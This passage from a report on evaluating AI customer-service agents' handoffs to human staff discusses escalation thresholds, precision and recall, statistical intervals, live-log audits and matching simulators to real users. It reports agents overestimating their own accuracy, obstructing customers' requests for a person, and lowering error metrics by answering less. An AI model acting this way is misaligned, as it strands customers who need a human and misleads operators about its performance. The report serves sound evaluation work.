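|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
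| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A value over 100% means the line never falls to one half, so the model would probably escalate most cases even with a hint that the prediction was certain. The larger model in a family was not consistently more or less cautious. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models weren't given the costs. Mistral Small's threshold would be exactly right if a transfer cost $6 and a miss cost $40.

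The researchers then removed the hint to infer each model's confidence in its own accuracy. If a model escalated as often without a hint as it did with a hint of 90%, they took 90% as its estimate of its own accuracy. The average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while the models were right in 75% to 80% of cases. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 comparisons (66%). GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some comments. Because this method infers confidence from behaviour, a general reluctance to escalate without a hint could look like overconfidence.

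Overconfidence lowers the agent's effective threshold for keeping a customer. If the agent overestimates its chance of success by 10 points, a threshold of 0.85 works like one of 0.75. It will then keep a customer when its true chance of success is 80%, at an average cost of $8 instead of the $6 a transfer would cost.

Asking a model how sure it is may not help determine when to escalate. In the healthcare test, the models' average stated confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95, and it was nearly the same for right and wrong decisions. Zheng and colleagues tuned a policy that escalated when stated confidence was low, but the policy didn't change any model's actions.

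DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to correct the models' decisions by telling two of them that acting on a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. Under that ratio, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. The table shows how often each model then made the better choice by this standard.

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
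| Hint and cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, cost ratio and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it also reasoned before deciding. GPT-5-mini gained from either change, perhaps because it does some reasoning even at its lowest setting. The GPT-5-mini results leave out the film task, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable.

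Training worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that read the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the lower-cost choice at least 98% of the time in every test with the hint, including the film task, which it had not seen in training. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84% on the two tasks they checked, and to between 48% and 68% at the 4:1 ratio. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but used an accuracy figure it had made up. The training taught it to apply the rule to a known *p*, so estimating *p* remains a problem.

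A support agent has to estimate *p* itself. It isn't given a figure such as a 91% chance of fixing a customer's phone, and the chance changes as the customer answers its questions. The experiment also leaves out customers who ask for a person, policies that limit refunds, and waits for staff. Human decisions in it are correct by definition. The cost rule therefore applies mainly to transfers that are needed because the agent is likely to fail. In the $640 case, the agent needs to notice a limit rather than estimate its chance of being right.

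Companies should test the exact prompt they plan to use, because an instruction that sounds cautious can make a model miss more escalations. Zheng and colleagues added a checklist that told models to look for risks and warned that a missed escalation was worse than an unnecessary one. Qwen3.5-9B's recall rose from 52% to 68%, but Gemma-3-4B's fell from 64% to 52% because it asked more clarifying questions instead of escalating.

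### Precision and recall above 90% at a bank

The distress agent in *Helping Customers in Distress*, which the British bank NatWest built, is much closer to customer service. A separate language-model component checks for customers who want to end the chat or show signs of vulnerability, and directs them to another channel, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team. Its handoff precision and recall were both above 90% on a set of trigger phrases. The paper doesn't give the number of phrases, the share that required a handoff, or uncertainty intervals for the two rates. It also reports about 3,000 simulated cases based on call transcripts, but these tested whether the agent correctly classified the problem as fraud, a scam or a dispute, and weren't used for the handoff figures.

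Trigger phrases are a reasonable first check, but customers may word things differently. Zheng and colleagues' program relied on lists of words and patterns. It recognised all 30 test phrases that used its own vocabulary but none of the 30 paraphrases, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath". NatWest's component is a language model and should handle paraphrases much better, but a test limited to trigger phrases can't measure by how much.

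The unreported share of cases that needed a handoff matters just as much. Suppose half the phrases called for a handoff, and precision and recall were both 90%. The component would have made unnecessary handoffs in 10% of the other cases. If only 5% of live customers need a handoff and the component's error rates stay the same, its precision falls to 32%, so about two in three handoffs are unnecessary.

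### How the share of due cases changes the scores

Precision depends on how common due transfers are in the test. If *d* is the share of conversations with a due transfer, *r* the recall and *f* the unnecessary-transfer rate, then

precision = *dr* / (*dr* + (1 − *d*)*f*).

The next table applies this to Agents A and B. Their recall and unnecessary-transfer rates stay the same, and only the mix of conversations changes.

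| Share with a due transfer | Precision, A | Precision, B | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | A is cheaper if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 51% | 89.5% | 95.1% | 4.8 transfers |
| 15% | 59% | 78% | 88.5% | 89.3% | 2.1 transfers |
| 50% | 89% | 95% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 1.2 transfers |

If test builders make a transfer due in half the cases, Agent A's precision rises from 59% to 89% without any change in its behaviour. The accuracy ranking also reverses. Even the better choice of agent can depend on this share (last column), because A's extra caution helps less when few customers need a person.

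Published test sets can differ greatly from a typical mix of conversations. For *Time to Transfer*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) collected 7,500 conversations between shoppers and chatbots on Taobao and labelled every message after which a human should take over. At least one such message appears in 92% of the conversations about clothing and 94% of those about make-up. If the scoring ignored timing, an agent that transferred every customer would score 92% to 94% for precision and 100% for recall on these conversations.

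In the Taobao experiment, staff took over from the AI agent in 65% of the chats assigned to it, although the company had chosen those chats because their issues were standard. Some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary.

Adding extra due cases to a test is still sensible because it gives a better estimate of recall for the same money. Evaluators can then use *r* and *f* to calculate precision and total cost at the share of due cases they expect in live service, or at several plausible shares, as in the table.

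### Fifteen due cases or 150

A 1,000-conversation test measures recall on only 15 cases if transfers are due in 1.5% of the conversations. An agent that catches 12 of the 15 has a recall of 80%, the same as Agent A's, but the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 93%. If it caught 120 out of 150, the interval would be 73% to 86%.

Because Agent A's recall is uncertain, so is its cost. At the prices above, it would cost about $3,700 per 1,000 conversations if its recall were 55% and about $1,770 if its recall were 93%. A test with 15 due cases can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

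These intervals use Wilson's formula. For an observed rate *x* in *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96, it is

(*x* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The simpler textbook formula, *x* ± *z*√(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n*), gives 60% to 100.2% for 12 out of 15, but recall can't exceed 100%. If the agent caught all 15, the textbook interval would shrink to exactly 100%, implying no uncertainty, while Wilson's would run from 80% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the textbook method to test language models, because that method assumes many independent samples. The method also fails for F-scores, which combine precision and recall. The paper found that bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the results, perform poorly on small tests too.

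Evaluators comparing two agents need about 290 due cases for each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in recall from 80% to 70%. If transfers were due in 15% of the test conversations, each agent would need almost 2,000 conversations, which is another reason to include extra due cases.

### Scoring late transfers

So far, a transfer made six turns late has counted the same as a prompt one. Liu and colleagues designed a score that gives partial credit. If an agent should transfer at position *q* in the conversation and does so at position *t*, the basic score is

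exp(−(*t* − *q*)² / 2*T*²),

where *T* sets how tolerant the score is. A transfer at the right moment scores 1. One that comes a single position early or late scores 0.61 if *T* is 1, and 0.95 if *T* is 3. If the conversation has several suitable moments, the nearest one counts.

Another setting, λ, weights early and late transfers differently. The exponent is divided by 1 − λ for late transfers and by 1 + λ for early ones. A positive λ therefore favours early transfers, which are better for the customer, while a negative λ favours late ones, which save staff time.

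| Transfer, with *T* = 3 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two turns early | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| On time | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two turns late | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Six turns late | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Liu and colleagues used λ = 0 for their main results, as did *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* (2021), which reused the score. The choice of λ can change how systems rank. On the make-up conversations, one of two systems did better when λ was −0.5 or below, and the other did better when it was −0.25 or above.

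The score has two drawbacks for testing an agent. It gives 0 to both a missed transfer and an unnecessary one, so it treats the two errors as equally serious. It also gives a very late transfer almost the same score as a missed one, although the customer who waited six turns did reach a person.

A company that has already priced missed and unnecessary transfers can also price late ones. Suppose each turn of delay after the window costs $3, up to the $40 cost of a missed transfer. If 40 of the 120 due transfers Agent A made came four turns late, its total would rise from $2,430 to $2,910. If 6 of Agent B's 60 came four turns late, its total would rise from $4,062 to $4,134. Evaluators should also report the share of due transfers made in time, because it doesn't depend on an estimated cost per turn. That share is 53% for A (80 of 150) and 36% for B (54 of 150).

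### Repeated runs

Running every scenario several times shows how consistent an agent is, and pass^k can summarise that if it counts correct transfers rather than state-check passes. But repeated runs don't replace new scenarios. Ten runs of 15 scenarios that call for a transfer give 150 conversations, but if the agent transfers the customer every time in the same 12 scenarios and never in the other 3, the extra runs add no information about cases outside the test.

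Usually the truth is somewhere in between. If *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same scenario, then *N* conversations with *n* runs per scenario are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.5, the 150 conversations are worth about 27, and the interval around a recall of 80% is 62% to 91% rather than 73% to 86%. Zheng and colleagues allowed for this problem. Their 320 test episodes were variants of 32 original scenarios, so they calculated their intervals by resampling the 32 scenarios.

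*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends calculating each task's success rate over its runs, then averaging those rates over the tasks. This can give a different result from pooling all the runs when tasks have different numbers of runs. Suppose two tasks each require a transfer, and the agent makes it in all 20 runs of one task but in none of the 5 runs of the other. Pooling the runs gives a recall of 80%, while averaging the two tasks' rates gives 50% because it weights the tasks equally.

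Chance differences between runs can also be larger than the differences evaluators hope to find. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that an agent's score on a full set of tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Scores still varied when they set the models' output to be as predictable as possible. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, by Bjarnason and colleagues' calculations, detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs of the whole set, and a gain of 1 point about 36. These were 500 programming tasks, so the numbers don't carry over directly to customer service. But they make Agent B's lead of 0.8 points in accuracy look even less meaningful, whereas Agent A's lead of 40 points in recall is far too large to be noise of this kind.

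### A minimum results table

The table below has the figures a reader needs to compare A and B. The intervals assume 1,000 different scenarios with one run each.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, and runs of each | 1,000, one run | 1,000, one run |
| Transfers due / not due | 150 / 850 | 150 / 850 |
| Recall | 80% (73% to 86%) | 40% (33% to 48%) |
| Due transfers made in time | 53% (45% to 61%) | 36% (29% to 44%) |
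| Unnecessary-transfer rate | 10% (8% to 12%) | 2% (1% to 3%) |
| Precision if 15% are due | 59% | 78% |
| Precision if 5% are due | 30% | 51% |
| Cost at $6 per transfer, $40 per miss and $3 per late turn | $2,910 | $4,134 |

Accuracy and containment are omitted because the agent that misses more due transfers scores better on both. If a company still wants them, they should appear below recall. A test with customers who ask for a person also needs separate rows for obstruction, such as the share of first requests that the agent honours. An agent could have a recall of 80% overall while missing nearly every transfer that is due only because the customer asked for it.

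The company also needs to know what happened to the customers who weren't transferred. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a study of customer-support agents, points out that an agent can lower its rate of false statements by answering less, asking more questions or handing off more often. The study therefore reports how often each agent answered, asked for clarification, handed off or ended the conversation. Breaking down missed transfers the same way helps developers find the cause. In the healthcare test, Qwen3-1.7B missed 97% of the required escalations and Llama-3.2-3B missed 90%. Qwen answered in 91% of the episodes that required escalation, while Llama asked a clarifying question in 70% of them.

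## Checking test results against live service

Simulated tests use invented customers, so the company also needs to check whether the agent treats real customers the same way. The log lists every transfer, so staff can read those conversations and decide which transfers were unnecessary. Missed transfers are harder to find because staff have to look for them among all the other conversations, and the log doesn't record whether the customer's problem was solved or the customer gave up.

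### Customers who leave without a word

According to *Closing the Service* (2026), many customers leave chats without signaling that they are finished, so companies typically close silent chats by a rule of thumb.

*Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) measured how misleading the records of silent chats can be. The study covered nearly 333,000 chats from May 2017 at a US telecom company where people handled every chat. Customers could type their question while they waited in the queue. Some then left without closing the window, so the system still assigned them to a worker, who answered after they had gone. In the log, these customers look exactly like those who read the worker's answer and didn't reply.

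The company counted only the 5.1% of customers who closed the window while waiting as having abandoned the chat. Another 24.4% may or may not have abandoned it. The researchers read a random 650 of these unclear chats and found that in 308 of them (47%) the customer had left before anyone helped. Using a program trained on those labels, they estimated the share at 52%, which brings total abandonment to 17.7%. The hand labels alone would give 16.7%, so reading 650 chats was enough to show that the company had counted only about a third of the customers who abandoned their chats.

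These customers left a queue while waiting for a person, so the percentages don't apply to chats with an AI agent. They are relevant after a transfer, though, because a correctly transferred customer may leave before a member of staff picks up the chat.

### What five live signals miss

Companies have several indirect signs of a missed transfer.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
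| Repeat contact about the same issue | A problem the agent left unsolved | Customers who gave up, or who came back through a channel the company can't link to the chat |
| Leaving after asking for a person | Possible obstruction | Due transfers that the customer never asked for |
| Complaints | Serious failures, in the customer's own words | Customers who don't know that the agent was wrong, or who don't bother to complain |
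| Reversals by staff | A wrong refusal or payment that staff later corrected | Every case that never reached staff |
| Satisfaction surveys | What customers thought of the service | Customers who don't answer |

All five signals also flag conversations where the agent did nothing wrong. In the Taobao experiment, 43% of chats were followed by another contact about the same issue within seven days, although people handled nearly all of those chats. A repeat contact is therefore weak evidence that an agent should have transferred the customer. Staff sometimes reverse a correct refusal as a goodwill gesture. Only 17% of the Taobao chats received a rating, and ratings probably reflect how the agent writes as well as whether it solved the problem.

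A company that searches its logs for signs of trouble and reads only the chats it finds can miss many of the bad ones. In *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents*, four judges read random chats from two companies' chatbots and marked those so bad that they wanted a human to "jump in and save the conversation". They found 95 in 1,100 chats at one company and 16 in 200 at the other. Searching for requests for a human, or for the chatbot's stock reply that it wasn't trained on a topic, would have caught 54% of the bad chats at the first company and 12% at the second. At the first company, 72% of the chats this search flagged were ones the judges had not marked. These chatbots were from 2017, and today's agents seldom admit that they don't understand, so searching for such a stock reply would now find little.

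### A random audit

The way to count missed transfers is to read a random sample of the contained conversations. The audit has five steps.

1. Choose a period and split its conversations by whether the agent called the transfer tool. A customer who got only a phone number belongs with the contained ones. Count customers who left the queue after a transfer separately, because the agent's decision may have been right.
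2. Draw a random sample from each group.
3. Remove the transfer message and everything after it from the transferred conversations, then mix the two samples. Readers who can see that the agent transferred a customer may be more inclined to think she needed it.
4. Have two people label every conversation with the same rule that the simulated test used. They need the customer's records and the policy in force that day as well as the transcript.
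5. Multiply the share of due transfers in each sample by the size of its group.

Suppose an agent handles 11,500 conversations in a month.

| Group | Conversations | Audited | Transfer due in the sample | Estimated total due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | 10,000 | 400 | 24 (6%) | 600 |
| Transferred | 1,500 | 300 | 240 (80%) | 1,200 |

The agent missed about 600 transfers. Its recall, the share of due transfers it made, is 1,200 / 1,800, or 67%. The containment rate for the same month is 87%, but it doesn't show the missed transfers.

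Estimating recall requires weighting the samples, because the auditors read one in five of the transferred conversations but only one in 25 of the contained ones. Each correct transfer in the sample therefore represents five in the log, and each missed transfer represents 25. Adding up the samples without these weights gives 240 of 264 due transfers, or 91% recall, which is too high.

### How uncertain the 600 is

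Wilson's formula shows that finding 24 missed transfers in 400 conversations is compatible with a true rate between 4.1% and 8.8%. The total number of missed transfers could therefore be from about 410 to 880, and recall from 58% to 75%. The 1,200 correct transfers are also an estimate, but its uncertainty barely widens the recall range. Reading 1,600 contained conversations instead of 400 would narrow the range around the estimated 600 missed transfers to between about 490 and 730.

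Small audits tend to overstate the agent's recall. If 6% of contained conversations should have been transferred, an audit of 20 has a 29% chance of finding none of them, and the company would report a recall of 100%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studies the same problem in legal document searches, where lawyers need to know how many relevant documents a search missed. Webber points out that people who check their own work this way have a perverse incentive to read less. In one of his examples, samples of 100 from each group give an average recall estimate of 31% when the true recall is 25%.

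Webber recommends calculating the interval by simulation. A program draws many plausible totals for each group based on the sample, calculates recall for each draw, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. In his simulated legal searches, 95% of this method's 95% intervals included the true recall, compared with 86% for the usual textbook method. He also found that putting about 80% of the reading into the group the search had left out gave close to the narrowest interval for recall. For 700 conversations, that split would be 560 contained and 140 transferred. It would narrow the range for recall from 17 points to 15 but widen the range for precision from 9 points to 13.

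Auditors can estimate the number of missed transfers more precisely by reading a larger share of the conversations that look suspicious, as long as they also read a random sample of the rest. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 contained conversations include a request for a person or are followed by another contact within a week, and these hold 450 of the 600 missed transfers. Reading 200 of the 1,500 and 200 of the other 8,500, instead of 400 chosen at random from all 10,000, would cut the margin of error from about ±230 missed transfers to ±180. In the estimate, each suspicious conversation read counts as 7.5 conversations and each of the others as 42.5.

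Labelling mistakes can distort the estimate more than chance does. If the auditors wrongly mark just 2% of the conversations that needed no transfer, those mistakes account for about a third of the 24 they marked, and the true number of missed transfers is nearer 410 than 600. Some conversations will stay unclear even after careful reading, such as one in which the customer stops replying after an offer of store credit. The auditors should calculate recall twice, once counting the unclear cases as needing a transfer and once not. If 12 more of the 400 were unclear, the estimate of missed transfers would range from 600 to 900 before allowing for chance. Phoning some of those customers would settle more cases than rereading the conversations.

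### The Taobao experiment

The experiment by Wang and colleagues is the best live evidence on what happens when people take over from an AI agent. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent and 345 to continue working without it. The experiment ran from 15 to 31 August 2024, after two weeks of baseline records. The agent handled only standard issues, which made up less than a tenth of all chats, and a worker was responsible for finishing each of its chats. The supervising workers still handled their other chats themselves.

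Supervising workers' chats on standard issues were about 15% shorter, and their ratings were 0.41 points lower on the five-point scale. Repeat contact rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance, but a second analysis that grouped the chats by hour found a rise of 2.5 points that probably wasn't due to chance. Ratings for the supervising workers' other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the agent let them give more attention to the harder cases.

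To see when takeovers worked, the researchers matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that a person handled from the start. The table shows the differences.

| How the agent's chat went | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged an issue beyond the agent's ability | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged the customer's frustration | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
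| The worker took over before any flag | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The lengths here differ from those in the paper, which estimated effects on the logarithm of chat length and treated them as percentages without converting them. The difference is small for small effects, but a 48% fall becomes a 65% fall.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to timing, because frustration flags tended to come late in the chat, after bad feeling had built up, while the other takeovers came earlier. Workers handled only 43% of the exchanges in a chat after a frustration flag, compared with 65% after a flag for a difficult issue, partly because a late takeover leaves less of the chat to handle. They had 5.1 exchanges with frustrated customers and 5.5 with the others, so their effort was only slightly lower.

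A more serious weakness is that the researchers matched customers on what they could observe before the agent did anything: the customer, the worker, the type of issue, and the tone and urgency of the first message. But they put customers in the frustrated group because of what happened later, and many of the customers matched to that group stayed calm throughout. Some of the 6-point gap in repeat contact would therefore appear even if the timing of the transfer made no difference.

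The experiment can't show how many transfers the agent missed, because nobody labelled which customers in the 3,874 chats without a takeover had needed a person. On average, these customers came back about as often as those served by people, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 1 point. But that average could still include a few hundred missed transfers, offset by customers whom the agent served unusually well. The types of takeover also don't separate customers who asked for a person from those who were only annoyed, and the experiment had no group of customers who asked for a person and were refused.

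### Other live comparisons

An online test in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) comes closer to addressing the question of refused requests. It randomly assigned about 2,700 users to an old or a new version of an assistant. With the new version, replies that sent a user to a person after a request fell from 5.60% to 3.08% of the assistant's turns, and replies that offered a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. The actual transfer rate changed little, from 8.56% to 8.20%, which the paper takes as evidence that the new version wasn't preventing transfers that users needed.

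That is encouraging but not conclusive. If the transfer rate counts users, the data are compatible with a fall of up to 2.5 points, which would be more than a quarter of all transfers. Even if the total held steady, the new version could be transferring fewer people who need it and more who don't. The rates for replies are shares of all turns, so they don't show what proportion of requests for a person each version honoured. A random audit of both groups would resolve all three doubts.

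*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a sound design for comparing two versions of an agent in live service. It assigns customers to versions at random, sends transfers from both versions to the same pool of staff with the same service targets, and checks that the groups had similar transfer rates beforehand. Assigning customers rather than workers also allows a repeat contact to be counted against the version the customer used.

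None of these studies followed customers whom an agent refused to transfer. A company could get similar evidence without refusing anyone entitled to a human. At a fixed point in borderline conversations, such as after a second failed fix, the system could transfer a random half of customers and leave the rest with the agent. If 43% of customers normally come back, the company would need about 1,050 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point drop.

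### Matching simulated requests to real ones

Evaluators can also use live records to correct the simulated test, whose customers may ask for a person too rarely or give in too easily. They measure how often real customers ask and how they respond when the agent deflects them. Suppose 1,380 of the 11,500 conversations (12%) contained a request for a person, and the agent deflected the first request in 600 of them. Of those 600 customers, 330 asked again (55%), 150 left (25%) and 120 went along with the agent (20%). The simulated customers should then ask in 12% of conversations and respond to a first deflection in the same proportions. Evaluators can set responses to a second deflection the same way, using what real customers did after theirs.

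A company can observe how persistently customers ask for a human only if its agent sometimes deflects those requests. If its current agent transfers everyone on the first request, the company may have to use logs from an older chatbot. Transcripts of phone calls with staff, like those behind the simulated customers in *Helping Customers in Distress*, can't replace these logs, because a caller who is already talking to an employee has no reason to ask for one.

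The rates should also match within groups of customers and problems. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) gives agents the same tasks with different types of simulated customer. One type keeps talking after the agent has given its decision. On tasks where the agent could transfer, 31.2% of conversations with this type ended in a transfer, compared with 3.8% for a neutral customer. The benchmark graded 152 of the 179 transfers for the persistent type as wrong. If these customers made up 10% of a test and the rest were neutral, about 6.5% of conversations would end in a transfer. If they made up 30%, the same agents would transfer about 12%.

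*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) offers a way to match the mix of problems in tests to the mix in live service. A language model reads each real conversation and writes down the customer's goal, a simulator pursues that goal with a fixed assistant, and the researchers compare how the real and simulated users behave. If the real customer asked for a person, the written goal should also include when. If the goal is only "wants to speak to a person", the simulated customer may ask at once, even if the real customer asked only after the agent had failed her twice.

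Matching the requests doesn't guarantee that the test is as hard as live service. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that an agent's success rate can differ between simulated and real customers, even when the simulators imitate people's style well. Comparing success rates at each level of task difficulty, it found that its own simulator was off by 6.9 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.5 playing the customer was off by 18.8. Success rates can also match by chance, so *CUEing User Simulators* checks whether the same conversations fail for the same reasons. It finds that no simulator is best on every measure.

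The audit provides the live transfer results to compare with the test results. If the agent's recall is 85% in the simulated test and 67% in live service, the evaluators should compare the two separately for each reason a transfer was due. If recall were similar for refunds over the limit but very different for requests for a person, that would mean the simulated customers ask for a person too clearly, or too rarely in conversations that go badly. The evaluators should change those customers, test again, and use a different month of live records for the final check. Otherwise, they may only fit the test to chance patterns in one month's records.

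### When a new agent changes who asks

The last check is whether the agent that did better in the original test still does better when customers ask for a person at a realistic rate. Suppose Agent D solves 88% of problems for customers who don't ask for a person but honours 50% of first requests for one, while Agent E solves 84% and honours 90%. The scores below weight these two figures by the shares of customers who don't ask and who do.

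| Customers who ask for a person | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87.2% | 84.1% |
| 7% | 85.3% | 84.4% |
| 12% | 83.4% | 84.7% |

The agents tie when the rate is about 9%. If the rate was 2% in the original test but is 12% in live service, the company should choose Agent E.

But the 12% comes from customers of the old agent. An agent that solves more problems will probably get fewer requests for a human, and one that repeats itself will get more. If customers learn that the new agent transfers people promptly, more of them may ask in their first message. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had the same problem, because their human volunteers had all talked to GPT-5.2. When they tested simulators with a Gemini agent instead, they warned that the new scores weren't directly comparable with the old ones, because the agent influences how customers behave.

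If the tie point, the request rate at which the two agents score the same, is close to the live rate, as it is here, the old records can't show which agent is better. The company can assign a small random share of customers to each agent, count the requests for a person separately, and use each agent's rate in its score. If customers ask Agent D for a person 7% of the time and Agent E 12% of the time, the scores are 85.3% and 84.7%, which are too close to pick one. The evaluators should audit both groups at the same time, because an agent that gets fewer requests may have solved more problems or may have driven more customers away before they asked.
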